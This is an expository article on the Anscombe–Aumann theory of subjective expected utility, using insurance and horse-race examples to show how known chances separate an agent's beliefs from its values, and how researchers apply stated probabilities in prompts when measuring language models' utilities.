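# Anscombe–Aumann objective lotteries and probabilities stated in prompts

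## Why can choices alone not separate what an agent believes from what it wants?

A choice under uncertainty depends both on how likely the agent thinks various events are and on how much it values their consequences. The Anscombe–Aumann framework, which the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1963, separates the two. It first measures values using gambles with known chances, such as bets on a roulette wheel, and then infers beliefs from bets on events whose chances nobody knows. Researchers who study large language models have borrowed the first step by writing a probability into the prompt and treating it as a known chance.

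A decision about insurance shows why we need such a method. Ada and Ben each own a house by a river. A flood would cost either of them $15,000, and a policy that covers the whole loss costs $1,000 a year. If paying the premium counts as one unit of harm for each of them, the uninsured loss is 15 units for Ada, in proportion to the money, but 75 units for Ben, who has few savings. Ada thinks the chance of a flood this year is 10%, while Ben thinks it is 2%. Going without insurance therefore exposes each of them to an expected harm of 1.5 units (0.10 × 15 for Ada and 0.02 × 75 for Ben). That is more than the 1 unit of harm from paying the premium, so both buy the policy.

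An insurer who sees the two purchases cannot tell the worried optimist from the relaxed pessimist. Raising the price does not help, at least if small sums matter to both buyers in proportion to their size, because each keeps buying until the premium reaches $1,500 and then stops. Any other probability of loss and weight on that loss whose product is 1.5 would fit just as well, such as 5% and 30, or 0.1% and 1,500.

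Economists often cannot separate beliefs from preferences using choices alone because, as Manski (2004) observed in *Measuring Expectations*, the same choices may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations. They commonly assume that people's expectations are accurate, which lets them use records of insurance claims in place of data on beliefs. Ericson, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, find that assumption unappealing because people often misjudge their risks. They cite Sydnor's 2010 work on home insurance, where distorted beliefs could explain the deductibles that people choose. An economist who assumes that those beliefs are accurate must instead conclude that the same people are extremely risk averse.

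Their remedy is to vary the policies on offer. Suppose that for Ben a $7,500 loss is 20 times as bad as the premium. A policy covering half the flood damage then spares him 0.02 × (75 − 20) = 1.1 units of expected harm, and it spares Ada 0.10 × 7.5 = 0.75. (This ignores the premium's small effect on how bad a loss is.) At $900, Ben buys the half policy and Ada does not, which gives the insurer some evidence of which customer is which. But the inference depends on assumptions about the form of their preferences, including that a dollar is worth the same to Ben whether or not the river has flooded. The policies available in real markets may also vary too little. When Ericson and colleagues applied the method to health plans sold in Massachusetts, they could rule out that all the customers perceived the same risk, but not that they all had the same preferences.

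### Credence, utility and expected utility

The percentages in the example are credences. An agent's credence in something is its degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1; many authors write "subjective probability" for the same thing. The units of harm are utilities with the sign reversed, a utility being a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Flood and no flood are the states, the mutually exclusive ways in which the uncertain event can turn out. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

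EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

When nobody knows the chances, the agent's credences replace the p's in the formula. Ada's expected utility is 0.10 × (−15) + 0.90 × 0 = −1.5 without insurance and −1 with it, so she buys insurance if she maximizes expected utility. Credence and utility affect the choice only through their product, so an observer who does not know one of them cannot work out the other.

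Utility has no natural zero or unit. We set "no flood, no premium" at 0 and the premium at −1 for convenience. If we multiply Ada's utilities by 10 and add 100, the three outcomes have utilities of 100 (no flood, no premium), 90 (premium) and −50 (uninsured flood). Insurance now has an expected utility of 90, and going without has 0.10 × (−50) + 0.90 × 100 = 85, so she still buys. In general, replacing u with a·u + b, for any positive a, turns every expected utility EU into a·EU + b and doesn't change the ranking of the options, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

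Ratios of differences stay the same after the switch. On both scales, the drop from the best outcome to the flood is 15 times the drop from the best outcome to paying the premium. The figures 15 and 75 each compare a person's loss with that same person's premium, so they do not mean that Ben would suffer five times as much as Ada. Choices under uncertainty give no way to compare the two people's losses.

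An observer needs gambles to learn even these ratios. If an agent only ever chooses between sure things, its choices show only the order of its preferences, and any numbers in the right order represent them equally well. To learn that the flood is 15 times as bad as the premium, rather than merely worse, an observer has to watch the agent choose between a small certain loss and some probability of a large one, and has to know what probability the agent has in mind.

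### Recovering both without known chances

Frank Ramsey, in an essay of 1926, and Leonard Savage, in a book of 1954, nevertheless showed how to get credences and utilities out of preferences without assuming a single known chance. Ramsey's idea, which *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* reconstructs, was to find a fair coin inside the agent's own preferences. He looked for an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to the agent in itself: say, that the number of pebbles in a certain jar is even. Suppose the agent prefers x to y, yet does not mind whether she gets x if the number is even and y if it is odd, or the other way round. If c is her credence that the number is even, then

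c·u(x) + (1 − c)·u(y) = c·u(y) + (1 − c)·u(x)

and since u(x) and u(y) differ, c must be 0.5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derive in a few lines. With the coin in hand, an observer can find the outcome that the agent values exactly as much as an even gamble between x and y. That outcome lies halfway between them in utility, and repeating the step fills in a whole scale. Credences come last. If x has utility 1 and y has utility 0, and the agent is indifferent between an outcome of utility 0.3 and a bet that yields x if it rains in Lisbon tomorrow and y otherwise, her credence in rain is 0.3.

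Savage started with an agent's ranking of "acts", where an act is any assignment of consequences to states. If the agent would rather win a prize if A happens than win the same prize if B happens, Savage inferred that it thinks A more likely. If the whole ranking obeys his axioms, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

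Separating belief from desire through choices alone demands a lot of the agent. It must have a preference between any two acts, including acts that nobody could ever offer it. When two acts give the same result in some state, that shared result must not affect the choice between them. The agent's preference between betting on A and betting on B must not flip when the prize changes, and there must be events fine enough to measure small differences in belief. Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 described choices in which many people break such rules. A very large set of choices that follows the rules can separate belief from desire, if we also assume that prizes keep their value from state to state, but the few choices an observer usually has cannot. Anscombe and Aumann simplified the task by adding lotteries whose probabilities are already known, such as a coin toss.

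### Why the question arises for language models

Interpretationism connects the question of what a language model wants with the question of whether it wants anything. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. The view goes back to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. The pattern in the system's behavior as a whole is enough, so the system need not be conscious or have a particular neuron that carries each belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a case of the kind the view fits, in which a software character run by a language model had an initial description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character then acted in ways that would tend to bring a party about, given what it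 had observed of its simulated world.

For an interpretationist, to have a belief is to be well predicted by the attribution of that belief. On this view, more information might not settle the case of Ada and Ben, because if two attributions predict everything equally well, there may be no fact that makes one of them correct. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder adds in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalize any behavior. He concludes that attributing them is useful only against some standard of what a rational agent in that position ought to believe. That seems right, though it leaves open how much irrationality the standard should tolerate, and people do not meet it either.

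The question matters whether or not one accepts interpretationism. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set the philosophical dispute aside and ask only whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. They note that evaluations of deception presuppose beliefs, since to deceive is to mislead knowingly. Their example has the same structure as the insurance purchase. A model reports that an event has a 60% probability, then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one when it does not, it is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so a model that simply wanted points should take it. Two explanations fit the refusal. The model's credence may be below one third, and the 60% may be only an elicited belief, a figure the model produces when asked. Or the 60% may be sincere,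 and losing one point may weigh more than one and a half times as heavily as winning two.

What a developer should do depends on which account is correct. If the model neglects flood victims because it underestimates how likely floods are, the developer should give it better information. That won't help if the model already estimates the likelihood correctly and neglects the victims anyway, because the problem is then its values.

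### What a forced-choice prompt looks like

Most attempts to measure a model's utilities use forced choices: the prompt presents two options and tells the model to pick one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used short descriptions of events as options, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They put each pair to the model repeatedly and in both orders, because the answer can depend on which option comes first, and recorded how often the model chose each one. They then fitted utilities to those frequencies. A prompt of this general form, with a stated probability in it, might read:

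> Which of these two situations would you rather see?
>
> Option A: A river town spends $1 million on a flood barrier.
>
> Option B: The town builds no barrier, and there is a 10% chance that a flood ruins the town next year.
>
> Answer with "A" or "B" only.

In the version without a stated probability, Option B becomes "The town builds no barrier, and a flood may ruin it next year", and the model has to estimate the likelihood itself. Mazeika and colleagues used both kinds of prompt. Their "standard lotteries" state the odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, while their "implicit lotteries" concern events such as an upcoming election and give no odds. The model's credences can affect its choice even when no option looks like a gamble, because the question in their template, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", can lead the model to infer what else would be true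 if the described event had happened.

Without the 10%, the researcher is in the insurer's position, with one observed choice and two unknowns, what the model believes and what it wants. Stating the probability is meant to remove the first unknown. If the model acts on the stated number, the researcher can vary it until the model changes its choice. A switch at 10% would then mean that, by the model's utilities, a ruined town is ten times as bad as the cost of the barrier.

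But the model's training text contained a great deal about rivers, towns and floods, so the model may assign its own probability to the flood. Suppose it acts on a credence of 2%, whatever the prompt states, and its utilities make the ruin of the town 40 times as bad as the cost of the barrier. It will decline the barrier, because the expected loss from the flood is only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 times that cost. A researcher who assumes the model is using the stated 10% will conclude that it regards the flood as less than ten times as bad as the cost, and will mistake its doubt about the flood for a lack of concern for the town.

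Researchers therefore need to test whether the model adopts the stated probability. If it acts on that number regardless of what else it believes about the event, its choices measure its utilities. If its own credence about the scenario replaces the stated probability, even partly, the researcher will mistake that credence for utility.

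## How did Anscombe and Aumann use known chances to separate the two?

Anscombe and Aumann used a roulette wheel, whose odds nobody disputes, as a standard of measurement. To measure how much an agent values a prize or a bet on an uncertain event, the observer looks for the gamble on the wheel that the agent likes exactly as much.

Anscombe and Aumann's seven-page paper, *A Definition of Subjective Probability*, opens by distinguishing two meanings of "probability". Bastianello and Vergopoulos quote the passage in *About Subjective Probability* (2023). In its original meaning, the word is "roughly synonymous with plausibility" and belongs to logic. In its other meaning, it belongs to physics, and we can determine it by counting the proportion of successes in some trials. In present terminology, this second kind is objective chance. *Assessing Strategic Risk* (Aumann and Dreze, 2005) later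 associates objective probabilities with repeatable or symmetrical processes, such as coin tosses and roulette spins. Reasonable people can expect to agree on those probabilities, but they may well disagree about an election or a horse race.

Anscombe and Aumann took chances as given because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown, in the 1940s, how to derive a person's utilities from preferences among gambles with known chances. Anscombe and Aumann still had to define the person's credences in terms of chances. They wanted an observer to be able to calculate both utilities and credences from the person's preferences, and they did not try to prove that chances exist or that the person accepts them.

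### Prizes, wheels and races

Suppose Clara can win a holiday in Japan, a bicycle or a pen, and likes them in that order. A roulette lottery awards these prizes with known chances. For example, she might win the holiday if a wheel with 100 equally likely numbers stops at 30 or below, and the pen otherwise.

A horse lottery depends on a race in which nobody knows the horses' chances. The states are the possible winners, and the horse lottery assigns a roulette lottery to each. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* compares this to a bettor who collects a voucher for a roulette bet instead of cash. We can write [R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ] for the horse lottery that pays the roulette lottery R₁ if horse 1 wins, R₂ if horse 2 wins, and so on. A prize on its own counts as a roulette lottery that pays it for certain, so an ordinary bet on horse 1 is [holiday, pen, …, pen].

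Anscombe and Aumann also considered roulette lotteries whose prizes are horse lotteries. Here Clara spins the wheel before the race, and the number decides which betting slip she will hold. She might have an even chance of getting either a slip that pays the holiday if horse 1 wins or one that pays it if horse 2 wins. These lotteries let an observer mix bets on the race in known proportions, and the proof depends on such mixtures.

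### Two matches and a prediction

To measure how much Clara values the bicycle, the observer offers her a choice between the bicycle and a spin that pays the holiday with chance q and the pen otherwise. She takes the spin when q is close to 1 and the bicycle when q is close to 0. If she takes the bicycle at 0.5 and the spin at 0.75, her switching point lies somewhere between, and each further question can halve the gap. Seven questions in all locate it to within one percentage point. Say that she switches at 0.6. Let the pen have utility 0 and the holiday 1. Then

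u(bicycle) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

In this procedure, called the standard gamble, the agent compares an outcome with a gamble that gives either the best prize or the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best prize that makes the agent indifferent between the two. The gamble doesn't depend on the race, so Clara's opinion of the horses cannot affect her answer.

Next the observer offers her a bet that pays the holiday if a horse called Merlin wins and the pen if he loses. The alternative is again a spin that pays the holiday with chance q and the pen otherwise, and this time she is indifferent when q is 0.3. If p is her credence that Merlin will win, then

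p·u(holiday) + (1 − p)·u(pen) = 0.3·u(holiday) + 0.7·u(pen)

Because the same two prizes appear on both sides, the equation holds only if p = 0.3, however much Clara prefers the holiday to the pen, as long as she does prefer it. The size of her utilities therefore doesn't affect how she matches the bet to the wheel, just as her beliefs about the race don't affect her choices in the standard gamble.

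Bets with two prizes are enough to determine all of Clara's credences about the race. Bastianello and Vergopoulos use this fact to build an alternative framework, where the agent ranks only bets that pay one prize if an event happens and a worse prize if it doesn't. Their method derives credences without a utility function, and they suggest it to experimenters who want to measure only beliefs.

With the two numbers, the observer can predict a choice that Clara has never faced. For example, she might have to choose between a slip that gives her the bicycle if Merlin loses and the pen if he wins, and a spin that gives her the holiday with chance 0.4 and the pen otherwise. The slip has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42 and the spin has 0.4, so she should take the slip. If her credence in Merlin were 0.35, the slip's expected utility would be 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 and she should take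 the spin. A small error in measuring either number could therefore make the prediction wrong.

The same arithmetic works for a horse lottery with a roulette lottery inside it. A slip that gives Clara the bicycle if Merlin loses, and an even chance of the holiday or the pen if he wins, has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. She should prefer the bicycle itself, which has a utility of 0.6.

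Before trusting such predictions, the observer can check whether the measurements are consistent. Sarin and Wakker (1997), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, point out that credences in events that cannot both happen should add up. If Clara matches a bet on a second horse, Juno, to a chance of 0.25, she should match a bet on "Merlin or Juno" to 0.55. Changing the prizes should not change the matching chance. A bet that pays the bicycle if Merlin wins and the pen otherwise should match a 0.3 chance of the bicycle, just as the bet with the holiday matched a 0.3 chance of the holiday.

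The insurer can now distinguish Ada from Ben. It first offers each of them a choice between paying $1,000 for certain and a spin of the wheel that may cost them $15,000. Ada, for whom the large loss is 15 times as bad as the small one, is indifferent when the chance of losing is 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. Ben is indifferent at 1 in 75, or about 1.3%. The insurer then offers each a small prize if the river floods, and finds the chance of winning the same prize on the wheel that they value equally. This chance is 10% for Ada and 2% for Ben, and it equals their credence in a flood if the prize is worth as much to them after a flood as in a dry year. Both buy the policy because their credence in a flood exceeds the chance of loss at which they would start paying to avoid it. But Ada thinks a flood is more likely than Ben does, while he considers the large loss worse relative to the small one.

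### What Anscombe and Aumann assumed

These predictions go beyond what the observer has measured, so they need assumptions about how Clara's preferences fit together. Anscombe and Aumann assumed expected utility twice. It holds for roulette lotteries that pay prizes, and it holds for roulette lotteries that pay horse lotteries. If u measures the value of roulette lotteries over prizes, and U that of horse lotteries and mixtures of them, then for any chance q

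u(q·R + (1 − q)·R′) = q·u(R) + (1 − q)·u(R′)

U(q·f + (1 − q)·g) = q·U(f) + (1 − q)·U(g)

where R and R′ are roulette lotteries, f and g are horse lotteries, and q·f + (1 − q)·g means a spin that yields f with chance q and g otherwise. Both equations concern known chances only. They do not yet connect the value of a bet on Merlin with Clara's opinion of Merlin, or even with how much she likes the prizes.

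Monotonicity supplies part of the connection. If Clara likes R′ᵢ at least as much as Rᵢ, then improving one entry of a horse lottery in this way cannot make the whole worse for her:

if Rᵢ ≼ R′ᵢ, then [R₁, …, Rᵢ, …, Rₙ] ≼ [R₁, …, R′ᵢ, …, Rₙ]

The symbol ≼ means "is no better than". *Subjective Probability*, a set of notes from UCLA, adds a separate assumption that if R′ is strictly better than R, then getting R′ whichever horse wins is strictly better than getting R whichever horse wins. Without some such condition, the theory would allow an agent who cares which prize it gets from a wheel but is indifferent among all bets on horses.

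The other connecting assumption is reversal of order, which means that Clara does not mind whether the wheel spins before or after the race. For a chance q and two horse lotteries,

q·[R₁, …, Rₙ] + (1 − q)·[R′₁, …, R′ₙ] ~ [q·R₁ + (1 − q)·R′₁, …, q·Rₙ + (1 − q)·R′ₙ]

where ~ means that she is indifferent. On the left, the wheel determines which slip she takes to the race. On the right, the race comes first, and the wheel then decides between the two roulette lotteries that the slips would have paid.

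One slip pays Clara the holiday if Merlin wins, and another pays it if he loses. Both pay the pen otherwise. If a coin toss before the race determines which slip she gets, the gamble is worth half the value of the first slip plus half the value of the second. If the coin is tossed after the race, she has an even chance of the holiday whatever Merlin does, which is worth 0.5. By reversal of order, the two gambles are worth the same to her, so the values of the two slips must add up to 1. Her credences must therefore behave like probabilities here, so if she values a bet on Merlin at 0.3, she must value a bet against him at 0.7.

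Aumann and Dreze describe the assumption as lacking substantive content in this setting, provided that nobody can change a bet on the horses after seeing the spin, or a bet on the spin after seeing the race. Someone who simply wants the holiday has no obvious reason to care about the order. But the assumption does exclude some agents, such as a pessimist who values every horse lottery at the utility of its worst case. For this pessimist, both slips are worth 0, and so is a coin toss between them before the race, but an even chance of the holiday after the race is worth 0.5. The pessimist satisfies the other assumptions and violates this one. Milder dislike of unknown odds can have a similar effect, so *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* (2024) treats the order as harmless under subjective expected utility but restrictive for agents with that dislike.

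### The modern form and the theorem

Most decision theorists now use a version that Peter Fishburn set out in 1970. It replaces the separate preferences over roulette lotteries and horse lotteries with a single ranking of acts. An act f, which is the same thing as a horse lottery, assigns a roulette lottery f(s) to each state s in a finite set S. A roulette lottery counts as an act that pays that lottery in every state. Ferreira (1972), in *On Subjective Probability and Expected Utilities*, thought Fishburn's approach more elegant but saw an advantage in the original two rankings, because they show how the subjective probabilities arise.

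Acts can be mixed state by state. The mixture α·f + (1 − α)·g is the act that gives, in each state s, the roulette lottery α·f(s) + (1 − α)·g(s). If f gives the holiday when Merlin wins and g gives the bicycle, an even mixture gives an even chance of the holiday or the bicycle when he wins. Under this definition, the wheel spins after the race. The modern version needs no separate assumption about reversal of order, because the definition already treats spinning the wheel before the race and spinning it after as the same.

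Bastianello and Vergopoulos state five axioms. Here f ≽ g means the agent likes f at least as much as g, and f ≻ g means it strictly prefers f to g.

1. Order: for any acts f and g, either f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
2. Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that α·f + (1 − α)·h ≻ g ≻ β·f + (1 − β)·h. No act is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
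3. Independence: for any acts f, g and h and any α above 0 and up to 1, f ≽ g exactly when α·f + (1 − α)·h ≽ α·g + (1 − α)·h. Mixing both options with the same third act, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
4. Monotonicity: if f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g.
5. Non-triviality: the agent strictly prefers some act to some other act.

According to the theorem, a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there are probabilities p(s) for the states, which add up to 1, and a utility function u, not the same for all lotteries, such that the agent ranks acts by

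U(f) = Σ p(s)·u(f(s)), summing over the states s

The utility of the roulette lottery f(s) is the average utility of its prizes weighted by their known chances, Σ f(s)(x)·u(x), where f(s)(x) is the chance of prize x in state s. The value of an act is the sum over states of the credence in each state times this average. Only one set of credences fits a given ranking of acts, and the utility function is also unique once we have chosen a zero and a unit.

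The probabilities are derived from the agent's choices, so the theorem strictly shows only that the agent behaves as if it held them as beliefs. HET Website concedes that calling them beliefs is "something of a leap". The leap is smaller for an interpretationist than for someone who thinks beliefs are inner states that cause the choices.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof extends Clara's two matches to every act. Suppose there are finitely many prizes, and let b be the best and w the worst. The agent must strictly prefer b to w. Otherwise it would be indifferent among all roulette lotteries and, by monotonicity, among all acts, which would violate non-triviality.

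*Every act has a matching chance.* By monotonicity, an act f is no better than getting b in every state and no worse than getting w in every state. By continuity, the agent is then indifferent between f and a lottery that gives b with some chance and w otherwise. We call that chance U(f). It is unique because, by independence, the agent always prefers a higher chance of b. By the order axiom, the agent prefers whichever of two acts has the higher matching chance, so U ranks all acts as the agent does. U is 1 for b and 0 for w. A roulette lottery R counts as an act that gives R in every state, and we write u(R) for its matching chance.

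*Mixing makes the values linear.* Suppose f matches a 0.8 chance of b and g matches a 0.4 chance. In an even mixture of f and g, independence lets us replace f with its matching gamble and g with its own, without the agent minding. What remains is a gamble on the wheel alone, in which the total chance of b is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The mixture therefore has the value 0.6. In general

U(α·f + (1 − α)·g) = α·U(f) + (1 − α)·U(g)

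The values combine in this way because they are chances on a wheel, which we know how to combine. The same reasoning gives the utility of any roulette lottery. If Clara has a 0.5 chance of the bicycle, 0.2 of the holiday and 0.3 of the pen, replacing the bicycle with its matching gamble gives her a total chance of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5 of the holiday. The lottery therefore has a utility of 0.5.

*An act splits into one piece for each state.* In a race with three horses, an act f = [R₁, R₂, R₃] can be split into three new acts, each of which keeps a different entry of f and gives the worst prize in the other two states. The wheel then selects one of these acts for the agent, each with a chance of one third.

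| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | R₁ | w | w |
| f₂ | w | R₂ | w |
| f₃ | w | w | R₃ |
| Equal mixture of f₁, f₂ and f₃ | ⅓ R₁, ⅔ w | ⅓ R₂, ⅔ w | ⅓ R₃, ⅔ w |

The agent would face exactly the same prospects in every state if it had a one-third chance of f and a two-thirds chance of w whatever happened in the race. These are two descriptions of one mixture, so they have the same value. Because values are linear and w has the value 0,

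⅓·U(f₁) + ⅓·U(f₂) + ⅓·U(f₃) = ⅓·U(f) + ⅔ × 0

and multiplying by 3 gives U(f) = U(f₁) + U(f₂) + U(f₃). HET Website's proof uses the same averaging for any finite number of states. In the original version of 1963, reversal of order is what would allow us to equate the two mixtures, since there the wheel may spin before the race.

*Each piece is a credence times a utility.* Consider f₁, which pays R₁ if horse 1 wins and w otherwise. The agent is indifferent between R₁ and a gamble that pays b with chance u(R₁) and w otherwise, so by monotonicity we can put that gamble in the place of R₁ without changing the value of the act. The result is a mixture of a plain bet on horse 1, which pays b if it wins and w if it loses, and the certainty of w. The plain bet has the weight u(R₁) in the mixture. If we now define p(1) as the value of the plain bet, linearity gives

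U(f₁) = u(R₁)·p(1)

Doing the same for the other horses and adding the results gives the theorem's formula. Without monotonicity, the value of an act would still be a sum with one term for each state, but the terms would not factor into a credence and a utility that is the same in every state. *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh, notes that such a representation cannot determine unique probabilities.

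*The numbers are probabilities, and there is only one set of them.* Each p(s) is a chance on the wheel, so it lies between 0 and 1. An act that pays b whichever horse wins has value 1, and by the formula its value is also p(1) + p(2) + p(3), so these add up to 1. No other p represents the same preferences, because the plain bet on each horse matches only one chance.

### What the method costs compared with Savage's

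Savage reached the same formula without a wheel, but he needed far more states. Suppose an agent ranks bets on the winner of a three-horse race. It prefers a bet on horse 1 to one on horse 2, and a bet on horse 2 to one on horse 3, but it would rather bet that either horse 2 or horse 3 will win than bet on horse 1. Credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 fit this ranking, but so do 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and no further comparison between bets on these horses with the same two prizes would distinguish these two sets of credences. Savage solved this problem by assuming that the agent also ranks bets on enough other events to divide the world into pieces as small as we like. Anscombe and Aumann used the wheel instead, because it provides as many small events as needed, with known chances. The race can then have as few as two horses.

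Anscombe and Aumann's approach is much simpler than Savage's. Sarin and Wakker call Savage's axioms appealing but his analysis complex, and attribute the popularity of Anscombe and Aumann's approach to its transparent axioms and simple proofs. The proof above needed little more than averaging, because acts whose outcomes are lotteries can be averaged. The outcomes of Savage's acts are plain prizes, and "halfway between" a holiday and a pen has no obvious meaning. Ramsey had to use the agent's preferences to identify an event equivalent to a fair coin toss before he could find such midpoints, whereas Anscombe and Aumann assumed known chances from the start.

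The agent in Anscombe and Aumann's framework must still rank many acts that nobody would offer. Sarin and Wakker imagine a bettor at a three-horse race who can really only stake $1 on horse 1, stake $1 on horse 2, or keep the dollar. Depending on the option and the winner, the bettor gains $9, gains $1, breaks even or loses $1. The framework requires preferences over every way of assigning these four results to the three horses. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such assignments, including some that pay the bettor whichever horse wins. (Sarin and Wakker give 81, apparently by computing 3⁴ instead of 4³.) The framework also requires preferences over the infinitely many ways of assigning roulette lotteries to the horses.

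Sarin and Wakker show that most of this is unnecessary. Besides the real options and the gambles on the wheel, their version needs only six bets, one on each horse and one against each horse. They assume directly that the agent is indifferent between an act and a wheel gamble that pays the same prizes with the matching chances, instead of putting a roulette lottery inside each state. For Clara, that means treating "the bicycle if Merlin loses, the pen if he wins" as equivalent to a wheel that pays the bicycle with chance 0.7 and the pen with chance 0.3. Horse lotteries that pay roulette lotteries are therefore a convenience for the proof, but Sarin and Wakker keep the wheel and the assumption that the agent accepts its chances.

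*A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2001) also does without the wheel, defining mixtures of acts from preferences alone. One advantage it lists is that the result holds even if agents distort the probabilities of a randomizing device. Clara would be such an agent if she privately believed that a nominal 0.6 chance on this wheel was really 0.7, and her bicycle's true utility would then be 0.7.

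An observer can use the same sort of choice to test for such private beliefs about a real wheel. Suppose Clara can pick which of the 100 numbers will pay the holiday. If she would not pay even a cent to swap any number for another, she thinks them all equally likely. Exactly one number must come up, so her credence in each is 1 in 100, and she believes a gamble that pays on 60 of them gives her a 0.6 chance of the holiday.

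## What must be true of the agent and the prizes for the method to work?

Even if an agent accepts every chance on the wheel, the observer will infer a wrong credence if the prizes are worth more to the agent in one state than in another.

### Prizes whose value depends on the state

Suppose Clara bets on tomorrow's weather, and the prizes are taxi rides that she has to use tomorrow. She thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, but any number of rides is worth twice as much to her in the rain. Let u(R) be the value in dry weather of a roulette lottery R over rides, with no rides at 0. An act that pays R in the rain and R′ in dry weather is then worth

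½·2u(R) + ½·u(R′) = u(R) + ½·u(R′)

Her friend Dora has a credence of ⅔ in rain and values rides the same in all weathers. For Dora, the act is worth

⅔·u(R) + ⅓·u(R′)

Clara's total is always one and a half times Dora's, so the two women rank all acts alike, and the wheel does not help to distinguish them. If one ride has a utility of 1 for Clara in dry weather and 2 in rain, she values a bet that gives her one ride if it rains at ½ × 2 = 1. She values a spin that gives her one ride with chance q, whatever the weather, at q × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 1.5q. She is indifferent between the bet and the spin when q is ⅔, so the observer records her credence in rain as ⅔, although it is ½.

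Clara satisfies all the axioms. Monotonicity excludes an agent who ranks roulette lotteries differently in rain and in dry weather, but doubling every utility does not change the ranking. The ranking determines Clara's utilities within each state only up to a choice of zero and unit, and no axiom requires the unit to be the same size in both states. The insurer could not use choices to compare Ada's losses with Ben's, and for the same reason we cannot use them to compare Clara's gains in the rain with her gains in dry weather. A difference in the zero would not matter, because if Clara dislikes rain and every outcome is five units worse on a wet day, every act loses the same amount of value and her choices stay the same.

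Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, states the general rule. If p(s) is positive in every state, we can choose any other positive credences q(s) and write

p(s)·u(x) = q(s)·[p(s)/q(s)]·u(x)

If we change the credences from p to q, multiplying the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s) exactly compensates for the change. The theorem's credences are therefore unique only if we stipulate that utility is the same in every state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who describes the uniqueness as "predicated on the convention that the utility function be state-independent". Ramsey's coin depends on the same convention. An agent who does not mind swapping the prizes for "even" and "odd" has a credence of ½ only if each prize is worth the same to her in both states, and her choices cannot confirm that it is.

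Two observers can even follow the convention and infer different credences from the same agent. Baccelli adapts an example from a 1990 paper by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, in which the state affects an exchange rate. Suppose a foreign coin, the crown, will buy one dollar if the incumbent wins an election and two dollars if the challenger wins. An agent who values small sums in proportion to their size is indifferent between $10 if the incumbent wins and $10 if the challenger wins. An observer who pays in dollars infers a credence of ½ in each outcome. A second observer pays in crowns. Ten crowns are worth $20 if the challenger wins, so the agent matches a bet of ten crowns on the challenger to a ⅔ chance of ten crowns, and this observer infers a credence of ⅔. Each observer has assumed that their own currency has the same value to the agent in both states. Common sense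 may favor the dollar if the agent shops in dollars, but an observer cannot learn that from the bets.

Aumann himself raised the difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage. His example was Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife wants to know his opinion of her chances, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out. If she lives, x dollars are worth x units to him, but her death might change the value of money to him in several ways.

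| After her death he would be | Value of x dollars then | What the bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious | √x | Different beliefs at different stakes |
| Ascetic | −x | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | Her death has probability 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | Her death has probability ⅓, when his credence is ½ |

Suppose the cautious husband has a credence of ½ in his wife's death and 0.1 in some event that can happen only if she lives. With $100 at stake, he prefers to bet on the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. With $9 at stake, he prefers to bet on her death, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. An observer who varies the stakes can discover that something is wrong, and experimenters can likewise vary the payoffs to check whether they shift the belief a language model reports. The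 observer can also detect a problem with the ascetic husband, because he prefers less money to more if his wife dies. But the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every axiom, and no further bets would expose the error.

### Attempts to recover the credence anyway

Savage answered by making the state part of the prize, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has survived" become different prizes. Baccelli objects that the agent must then rank impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and she has survived" even if the operation kills her.

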